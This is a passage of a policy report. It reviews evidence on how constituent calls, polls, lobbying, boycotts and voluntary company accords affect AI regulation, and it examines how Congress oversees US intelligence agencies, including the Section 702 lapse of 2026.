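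Local voters can limit how much power or water a data center uses, but zoning rules do not determine which tests a developer runs on a model or when it stops training. Within two days of the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centers need and to provide new environmental protections. These promises addressed the issues people had voted on but did not cover the safety of OpenAI's models.

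## Constituent campaigns and pressure on the companies

OpenAI made its November promises about data centers without waiting for a law. People can sometimes get a company to do this through boycotts, protests or pressure from its staff. More often, campaigners ask the public to write to, call or visit legislators, hoping the legislators will constrain the company. Political scientists have run experiments on contacting legislators, so they know more about how well that works than about the effect of boycotting an AI product.

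### Calls and emails from constituents

Campaigners usually approach the legislators they think they can persuade, so a legislator who gets many calls and then votes yes might have voted yes anyway. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators hear from constituents.

In 2011 an alliance of school health groups in Michigan campaigned for a law requiring every public school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, describe how a consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short account of the bill and offered to connect them at once to their state legislator's office. The researchers assigned legislators to get 22, 33, 65 or no calls. Those assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

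In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) reports that legislators with a target of 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those with a target of 22. Bergan suggests that a few calls are enough because state legislators so rarely hear from constituents. The calls also had a similar effect in both parties and in safe and competitive districts.

Bergan found a larger effect in an earlier experiment, published in 2009, in which constituents emailed New Hampshire legislators about smoke-free workplaces. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 points. *Writing Your Representatives*, which compares the two experiments, reports that each legislator got only about three emails.

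Even a large effect may not be enough to pass a bill. In April 2006 the New Hampshire Senate rejected a ban on smoking in restaurants and bars, which appears to be the legislation the emails supported. The Dartmouth's *N.H. smoking ban fails by single vote* (2006) mentions a poll, paid for by a supporter of the ban, in which 79% of residents were in favour. Voters replaced three of the opposing senators that autumn, and the new Senate passed a ban by 17 to 7, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire’s Smoke-Free Law is…* The group's political arm had campaigned in that election and credits the smoking issue for the result. But 2006 was also a Democratic wave year, so the result is as hard to interpret as those of the 2026 AI races.

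### Polls, and whether legislators read them

Constituents who call are rarely typical of their district, so a poll gives a legislator a better idea of what the district thinks. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session. They sent half of the state's legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

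Coppock argued in 2014 that the results that legislators received in this experiment had spread to colleagues with similar views, which would have nearly doubled the total effect. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2016) corrected a coding error in that calculation and concluded that there was not enough evidence that the information had spread.

A bigger attempt to inform legislators failed. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on an online dashboard. Only 11% did so in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. The difference may be that the New Mexico legislators did not have to look anything up and received the results shortly before a vote on the same subject.

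Campaigners for AI rules can cite several favourable polls. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In Britain, YouGov research with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, found that 79% of people wanted an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

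These figures are consistent enough that a legislator can safely assume most people want stricter rules, but they are less useful for choosing between bills. The Data for Progress result covers a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so someone who wanted only the pause might have said yes to both. If the New Mexico result carries over to AI, campaigners would do better to pay for polls in particular districts, on a bill about to get a vote, than for another national survey.

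### Who gets a meeting

Members of Congress have much less time for constituents than state legislators do, and they make more time for those who donate. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted House members to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked the offices of 191 members to each meet with about a dozen local people. All of them had donated to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this to only a third of the offices, chosen at random. It told the other offices that the visitors were constituents.

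People described as ordinary constituents met the member or the chief of staff, the most senior aide, in 2.4% of cases, compared with 12.5% for people described as donors. The request did not say that the donors had given to that member, so the offices may have been thinking of money they could raise later. About 43% of offices gave the ordinary constituents some kind of meeting, but mostly with junior or local staff.

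Kalla and Broockman could not show that these meetings changed policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, equally often in both groups, and it never came to a vote. But the result gives some reason to worry about AI policy, where a few investors and company executives have given tens of millions of dollars while most of the public has given nothing.

### An email campaign at the height of Brexit

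AI is now far more controversial than bullying policy was in Michigan, and a 2019 British experiment is a closer match in that respect. People's Vote, a group that wanted a second referendum on leaving the European Union, emailed supporters whose members of Parliament had not backed one and asked them to write to their MPs. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports the results for 119,362 supporters, a fifth of whom got no email. Within three days, 3.4% of those who got the email had written to their MP through the group's website, compared with about 0.1% of the others. That came to 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each.

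The wording of the request made little difference. Half of the emails told supporters that their MP disagreed with them. On average, this did not make supporters more likely to write, although it did make past donors more likely to do so. Another variation, which stressed how little time was left, had no effect on anyone.

The researchers counted messages but did not measure what MPs did with them. Parliament never approved a second referendum, and Britain left the European Union in January 2020. One of the researchers was working for People's Vote when the experiment ran, though the team had published its analysis plan in advance.

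| Place and issue | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, school bullying | Phone calls from constituents | Votes | 12 points more support |
| New Hampshire, smoking | About three emails per legislator | Votes | 20 points more support |
| New Mexico, state spending | Poll results for the legislator's district | Votes | Votes matched local opinion much more often |
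| US House, ban on a chemical | Whether visitors were described as donors | Meetings with the member or chief of staff | 12.5% for donors, 2.4% for constituents |
| UK Parliament, Brexit | Emails asking supporters to write | Messages to MPs | 3.4% wrote, against 0.1% |

All three experiments that measured votes took place in state legislatures, on subjects that got little national attention. The two in national legislatures measured only meetings or messages. None of the five shows that constituents can change votes in Congress on a subject as prominent as AI. Bergan expects the effect to be smaller on well-publicized issues that divide the parties. By December 2026 AI was well publicized but did not yet divide the parties clearly, so legislators may still be more open to persuasion on it than MPs were on Brexit.

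A current phone campaign also asks for much more than the Michigan callers, who wanted a yes vote on one bill. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* gives callers a script with six requests and suggests that they choose up to three. The six include supporting a ban on superintelligence and a bill to make companies keep an off switch, holding hearings, and finding out about the Trump administration's dealings with China. A member of Congress could agree to the hearings and ignore the bills. If callers picked different requests, it would also be harder for the office to see what its constituents wanted most.

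### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI relies mainly on private briefings. Its staff meet parliamentarians, explain why some scientists fear that AI could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. The statement says that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security" and calls on Britain to introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems. The group began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures.

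These figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff. The evaluators disclosed this conflict of interest. They relied on ControlAI's own data and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. The evaluation estimates that these emails alone produced only five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI reports a success rate of 48.5% for its meetings, or about one signature for every two meetings. This rate excludes people who signed without a meeting, so it is lower than the ratio of all 125 signatures to the 160 meetings. On these figures, one meeting produced about as many signatures as 500 to 1,000 emails.

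The gap is much smaller in hours of work. About three staff spent 16 months lobbying British parliamentarians, which is around 60 working hours for each signature. If an email takes a supporter five minutes, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take between 83 and 167 hours, all of it unpaid. The effects of the two methods are also hard to separate, because an MP who has had a dozen emails about AI may be more willing to accept a meeting.

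Meetings may work well because few parliamentarians have anyone to advise them on AI. García Martínez, who gave the briefings, estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians the group had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom spent most of their time on constituents' personal problems. García Martínez found it effective to show parliamentarians a 2023 statement on extinction risk and let them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it.

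But the people who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation, so the success rate does not show how well the briefings would persuade Parliament as a whole. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer avoided this problem by running four experiments with professional lobbyists in two American state legislatures, and they found no effect from the lobbying. ControlAI may have had an easier task, because many parliamentarians had no settled opinion on superintelligence. Still, its results would be more convincing if it had chosen at random whom to approach first.

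Signing a statement is also much easier than voting for a law. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split about equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 of the 650 MPs signed. Some signatories went further. In March 2026 one of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

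The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. It finds that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians unusually quickly for its size, but that Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law achieved much more. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in 2008. Public concern about climate change was already well established, and more than 100 organizations had joined the campaign. Letters can evidently help to pass a law, but perhaps only in far greater numbers than ControlAI's supporters have sent.

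AI companies also have better access to ministers, who decide which bills the government introduces. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers in Britain's technology department held 37 meetings with Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and 28 with all non-industry groups combined. The records do not cover companies' meetings with ordinary MPs, so those meetings cannot be compared with ControlAI's 160.

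### What AI-written mail does to the value of a letter

Legislators have traditionally treated a letter as a sign that someone cared enough to write it, but AI removes most of the effort. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators could tell AI-written letters from human ones. Students wrote letters on six subjects, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produced more in the same style. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. Their own account, Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, reports that legislators answered the machine-written emails only 2 percentage points less often than the human-written ones. The gap was about 4 points on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, and close to zero on gun control and health.

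A reply is an imperfect measure, because an office may send a standard answer to an email it suspects is fake. Some of the machine-written emails also contained obvious mistakes. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Current models rarely make errors like that, so legislators would presumably find AI-written mail even harder to spot today.

Legislators may respond to AI-assisted mail by trusting all mail less. Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP, estimates that AI helped write half of the emails the office receives, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026). UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* reports that another Labour MP, Graeme Downie, has stopped answering campaigns that let people write to their MP with a click, so his staff can concentrate on individual letters. ControlAI and People's Vote both gave their supporters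 tools of this kind.

The number of messages may have stopped mattering before AI made them so easy to produce. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* surveyed state legislators and found that message volume did not affect their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. The study argues that once sending an extra email takes almost no effort, legislators look at whether they trust the sender. This fits Michigan, where 65 calls had no more effect than 22. It also gives campaigners a reason to prefer phone calls, visits and letters about a constituent's own experience, which are still hard to produce in bulk.

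AI could also make constituents' mail more representative. mySociety's *WriteToThem Insights* examined 5,400 messages that British people sent to their representatives through its website in the third quarter of 2025. Messages about policy came mostly from better-off areas. AI may now help people who find formal writing difficult to send a clear letter, but an office that throws out everything that looks machine-written would ignore them along with the fake letters.

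### Irreplaceable and the nuclear freeze

In the first week of December 2026, an American group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign has a budget of at least a million dollars and is modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, according to CityNews.

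The nuclear freeze campaign began in 1980 with a proposal by Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, that the United States and the Soviet Union simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on both sides. The proposal was simple enough to fit on a ballot paper, and in 1982 voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. Hundreds of thousands of people marched for it in New York that year.

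Congress's response committed it to very little. The House narrowly rejected a nuclear freeze resolution in August 1982 and passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union adopted the freeze.

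The movement may still have influenced arms control. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits public protest with pushing Reagan towards the negotiations that led to a 1987 treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Others give more of the credit to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. If Wittner is right, a campaign that doesn't get what it asks for can still make a government more willing to accept something smaller. Irreplaceable could succeed in the same way if its demand for a halt made audits and incident reports look moderate.

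Congress had more control over nuclear weapons than it has over AI. It funded every missile and could have stopped the MX by refusing the money, whereas halting AI developers would take a new law. Supporters of the nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together, which answered the objection that the Soviets would race ahead. An AI campaign needs a similar answer about China. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because outsiders can see a large data center but cannot easily tell what its computers are doing.

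### Boycotts and protests

A boycott can work without the support of 60 senators, but its organizers have to persuade enough customers to leave or make the company fear that they will.

The clearest case of public pressure in 2026 followed the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. A campaign called QuitGPT was already asking people to cancel ChatGPT because of Greg Brockman's political donations, and the agreement brought the campaign a much bigger audience. Over the following weekend, far more Americans than usual deleted the ChatGPT app, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and within days OpenAI added terms against intentional surveillance of Americans.

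This was a real concession, and it came faster than any that a legislature obtained from OpenAI that year. But OpenAI's own employees and many journalists were also criticizing the deal, so the concession can't be credited to the boycott alone. The word "intentional" also left what the new terms prohibited open to dispute. People who left ChatGPT for Claude moved their money to another leading developer. That can reward the company with the better policy on surveillance, but it doesn't slow the development of more powerful models, which both companies were pursuing.

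Protesters who wanted a company to stop altogether have achieved much less. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter spent about a month on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding an end to the race for more powerful AI, but Anthropic carried on. A company can change a contract and lose little, but meeting a demand like Reichstadter's would mean giving up most of its business.

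Protests can also affect a company through its investors. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined share prices around protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. Protests lowered share prices more when they concerned workers or consumers and when they got more press coverage. The effect was smaller for companies that the press had already covered heavily, because investors had other information about them.

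The last of these findings is discouraging for protesters against AI, since few companies get more coverage than the leading developers. The subject of their protests may also be a problem, because a protest about extinction gives investors less reason to expect lost sales or a strike than a protest by customers or staff does. Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until November 2026, so before then a protest could not have moved its share price. Even when a protest lowers a company's share price, the company may not change its conduct, which King and Soule did not measure.

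### Staff and shareholders

AI developers depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so those researchers have more influence than most customers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise, which no law had required it to make or keep.

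OpenAI's staff made Brockman drop a political donation in 2026, but they had shown much greater strength in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board existed partly to restrain the company if its products became dangerous. Employees can therefore weaken a check on their employer as well as provide one, particularly when much of their wealth depends on the company's value.

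Public warnings by staff have so far had more effect on legislators than on employers. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, researchers from other companies supported his warning. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said Coxon was right. Jason Wolfe, who still worked at OpenAI, described the pace of progress as "frankly terrifying" and said that no one company or country could solve the problem alone. If Wolfe is right, even a successful staff campaign at a single developer would achieve little, because the others would continue.

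Shareholders can vote on proposals, but at two of the largest AI developers the founders can defeat any proposal they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent company, Alphabet, hold special shares with extra votes. In 2024, investors proposed that both companies report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation. Both proposals failed despite considerable support from outside shareholders. Even when such proposals pass, most are only advisory. Shareholders also have a weaker interest in preventing a catastrophe than the public does, because they can lose no more than they invested, while other people bear the rest of the harm.

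Direct pressure has worked better when an official could back it with legal force. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk objected for months. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the plan in court, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

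### Can a voluntary promise prevent a law?

A company's concession to public pressure may reduce demand for stronger measures. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. They told some participants about companies' voluntary programs to reduce environmental harm. Hearing about even fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek strict government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

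In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. CityNews reports that the accord did not rule out future regulation but dealt mostly with voluntary measures, such as having internal and outside auditors assess safety. The accord included all the leading American developers, which closely matches the conditions under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect.

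Companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of how well they would keep such an accord. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used only public evidence to score 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration. On average, the companies earned about half of the possible points. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, although companies may do more than they disclose.

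In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking a promise on AI safety. Google was one of 16 companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including a promise to be open about how it tests its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and the parliamentarians could not penalize it.

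The September accord does not seem to have satisfied the public or Congress. Members of Congress kept proposing stricter rules in the following weeks, including Jayapal's charters and Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser, whose organization campaigns for compulsory audits, said in December that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws. Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also called for some binding rules. In the experiments, by contrast, the voluntary programs were an alternative to regulation.

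But the accord could prevent a law without persuading everyone. Trump could cite it when vetoing a bill, and a few hesitant senators could cite it when blocking one. It is too early to say whether this will happen, because neither chamber has yet voted on a bill that covers the same issues.

Legislators who want a law could also use the accord. The companies have already accepted outside audits in principle, so they would find it awkward to oppose a bill that required the same audits. They would probably argue about the details, especially who chooses the auditors, who sees the results, and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

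## How legislatures oversee intelligence agencies

Until the mid-1970s, Congress mostly trusted American intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. Small subcommittees of the Armed Services committees oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes their supervision as nominal. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Congress had also recently learned of secret CIA operations in Chile. Within weeks, each chamber had voted for an investigation or was preparing to do so.

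The Senate's Church Committee, led by the Idaho Democrat Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies from January 1975 to April 1976. It found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail for two decades and had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had received copies of millions of telegrams from three companies. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation. These abuses had gone on under presidents of both parties. A parallel House committee under Otis Pike had less success, because the House voted against publishing the committee's final report, which then leaked.

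The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a court that meets in secret and required the government to get the court's approval before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. President Carter ordered the agencies to keep the new committees informed, and in 1980 Congress turned his order into law. Later scandals led to most of the other changes in oversight.

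### The working parts

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Reports and briefings from the agencies | Questions, objections and sometimes a law | Agencies judge what is significant, and members cannot repeat what they learn |
| Covert action findings | The president's written approval | A chance to object, usually in advance | Congress has no veto, and the president may tell only eight leaders |
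| Budget | The agencies' spending requests | A yearly authorization and a separate appropriation | Appropriators can fund what the intelligence committees reject |
| Confirmation | A nominee for director | Answers, promises and a Senate vote | The president can install an acting director |
| Inspectors general | Complaints and internal records | Reports to the agency's head and to Congress | The president can fire them |
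| Sunset clauses | A surveillance power with an expiry date | Renewal, new limits or a lapse | Surveillance can continue after a lapse |

The National Security Act, the 1947 law that created the CIA, now requires agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned ones. Agencies must also report illegal activity and serious failures. The act makes an exception to protect "sensitive intelligence sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters". It sets no penalty for omissions, which the committees can't easily detect.

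Stricter rules apply to covert action, which means trying to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role, for example by secretly arming rebels. The president must first approve a "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. The statute, also on govinfo, requires a written finding unless the country has to act immediately. Both intelligence committees normally receive it before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", who are the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

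Members who dislike a finding can object in private or try to cut off its funding. Both are difficult for eight people who can't consult their colleagues or most of their staff. The Bush administration used similarly restricted briefings for an NSA warrantless wiretapping program. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate what he had heard. He kept a sealed copy, and the program continued. The public learned about it from the *New York Times* more than two years later.

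A president can also tell Congress late. The 1980 law required only that presidents who had not given notice in advance do so "in a timely fashion". On 17 January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran. Several months later, the CIA's director, William Casey, reportedly signed an agreement promising leaders of the Senate committee advance notice whenever an operation was about to supply significant military equipment for the first time (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Congress found out about the Iranian missiles that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the deal. In 1991 Congress banned retroactive findings but left the words "in a timely fashion" in the law.

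Agencies may spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it. Each year the intelligence committees write an authorization bill with a secret annex, and the appropriations subcommittees on defense supply the money. The public sees little beyond the total, which was $76.5 billion for the main intelligence program in fiscal 2024. Congress can get around the authorization requirement by declaring in an appropriations law that the intelligence spending in it counts as authorized. The agencies kept working through fiscal 2006 to 2009 even though Congress passed no intelligence authorization for those years.

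The Senate votes on nominees for CIA director and for director of national intelligence, who coordinates all the agencies. Senators can use a nomination to get information that the administration would rather withhold. In February 2013, the day before John Brennan's confirmation hearing for CIA director, President Obama agreed to show the intelligence committees secret legal opinions about killing American citizens abroad, which members had been requesting for months. A president can avoid this bargaining, at least temporarily, by choosing an acting director. When Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in May 2026, President Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, acting director. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, Pulte served until the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton on 28 July.

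Inspectors general investigate an agency from the inside. Congress gave the CIA a Senate-confirmed inspector general in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair convinced it that the agency would not police itself. A 2010 law added one for the director of national intelligence and others at four defense agencies. In September 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence community, told the intelligence committees that the acting director of national intelligence was withholding a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

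The Government Accountability Office, Congress's own auditor, would be harder for a president to silence. The 2010 law reaffirmed the office's authority to audit intelligence agencies. But the next year, the director of national intelligence issued a policy that promised cooperation except on "intelligence capabilities and activities". That exception covers most of what Congress would want the office to examine.

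Congress also puts expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, on some surveillance powers. Legislators normally have to pass a bill to limit an agency, but when a power is due to expire, they only have to withhold their votes for renewal. The agency's supporters may therefore have to accept limits to keep the power.

### Clapper, Snowden and the Amash amendment

On 12 March 2013, at a public hearing, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and then, "Not wittingly." The NSA was collecting records of a large share of Americans' phone calls, showing who had called whom, when and for how long. Wyden knew this because he sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. His staff had sent Clapper's office the question the day before, and afterwards they gave him a chance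 to correct his answer, but he didn't change it.

The reporting duty had partly worked, since the committee knew about the program. But Wyden could not tell the public that Clapper's answer was false without revealing a secret. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, but the Senate itself could still have punished him. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress* (2019) describes a basic conflict between democracy, which needs informed voters, and intelligence agencies, which work by restricting information.

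In June 2013 newspapers revealed the program, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Clapper first told a television interviewer that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later wrote to the committee that the answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had been thinking of a different program. He stayed in his job until January 2017. The Justice Department never charged him with making a false statement, and the five-year time limit for doing so ran out in March 2018.

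Many other legislators had renewed the law behind the phone program without knowing what the program did. In 2011 the administration sent Congress a description of the program for members to read before they voted, but the House Intelligence Committee did not make it available to the rest of the House.

On 24 July 2013, seven weeks after the first newspaper story, the House voted on an amendment by Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican. It would have stopped the NSA from spending money to collect the phone records of people who were not under investigation. The White House and the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee opposed the amendment, and it failed 205 to 217. Both parties were deeply divided, and seven members could have reversed the result by switching sides.

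The vote showed the program's supporters that they might struggle to renew the law when it expired in 2015. In 2014 a federal privacy board said it had not found a single case in which the program made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the program was illegal. The law lapsed on 1 June, and a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the government's bulk collection of phone records. The intelligence committees had known about the program for years without stopping it. Snowden's leak started the process that ended it, but because the law had an expiry date, Congress could not leave the matter to the courts.

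### The CIA interrogation report

The Senate committee showed more independence when it investigated how the CIA detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA began the program in 2002 but did not brief the full committee until September 2006, hours before President Bush announced it publicly. The committee opened its investigation in 2009, after learning that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records in a building that the CIA provided.

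The committee approved a report of more than 6,700 pages in December 2012, by nine votes to six. It then argued with the CIA and the White House for two years about what the public could read, and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The report concluded that the CIA's methods, which included waterboarding, were not effective for getting information. It also found that the agency had repeatedly misinformed the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The CIA admitted mistakes but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and said some detainees had provided useful intelligence. Republicans on the committee objected that the investigators had relied on documents and had not interviewed the officers involved.

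In January 2014, CIA employees searched computer files that the agency had set aside for Senate Intelligence Committee staff who were investigating it. The employees suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review that the agency had not meant to share. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, revealed the search on the Senate floor that March, and CIA director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked into Senate computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the files, and Brennan apologized. A panel he had appointed recommended no punishment, and the Justice Department brought no charges.

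The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the CIA's interrogation program helped to prevent a later president from restarting the program in the same way. President Obama had already ended it by executive order in 2009. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to restrict every agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, and this became law. The committee showed that determined investigators with access to records could establish what an agency had done. But they took almost six years to publish even a summary, and no one lost a job over the CIA's search of their files.

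### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the calls, texts and emails of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. Agencies use it on nearly 350,000 targets a year. When a target communicates with an American, the agencies also collect the American's side of the conversation, and the FBI can search for it later. Legislators from both parties have long wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' communications. In April 2024 the House split 212 to 212 on that requirement, so it failed, and Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years.

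When the two years ended, Trump asked for a renewal without changes, but House Republicans could not agree on one. Kim (2026), in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, describes two defeats for their leaders in the early hours of 17 April. The House first rejected a five-year deal with some changes. Twenty Republicans then helped to block an unchanged 18-month renewal, and the House settled for an extension to 30 April.

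On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The bill would have required federal agents to get a lawyer's approval and write a justification before searching for an American, but not to get a warrant. Speaker Mike Johnson had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency to win conservative votes, and the Senate would not accept it. Congress instead passed a 45-day extension, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

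*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that negotiators seemed to be making progress until Trump chose Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was known for using his housing post to attack Trump's opponents. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew Section 702 while he was in charge, because they feared he would misuse the information it collected. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218 and left for a recess. *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that this all but guaranteed a lapse, and the law expired the next day.

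The surveillance continued after the lapse because the special court approves it for a year at a time, and its approval of 17 March 2026 remains valid until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to hand over communications can still face fines of $250,000 a day. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that by mid-July lawmakers seemed in no hurry to act. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse.

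The administration was also withholding information that bore on the decision. In its March ruling, which is still secret, the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff complained on 26 October that it had done neither. The government had publicized that the FBI followed the rules in 98.9% of its searches for Americans, and the Justice Department's inspector general had found a similar rate of 98.6%. But those figures may leave out any filtered results that nobody recorded as searches.

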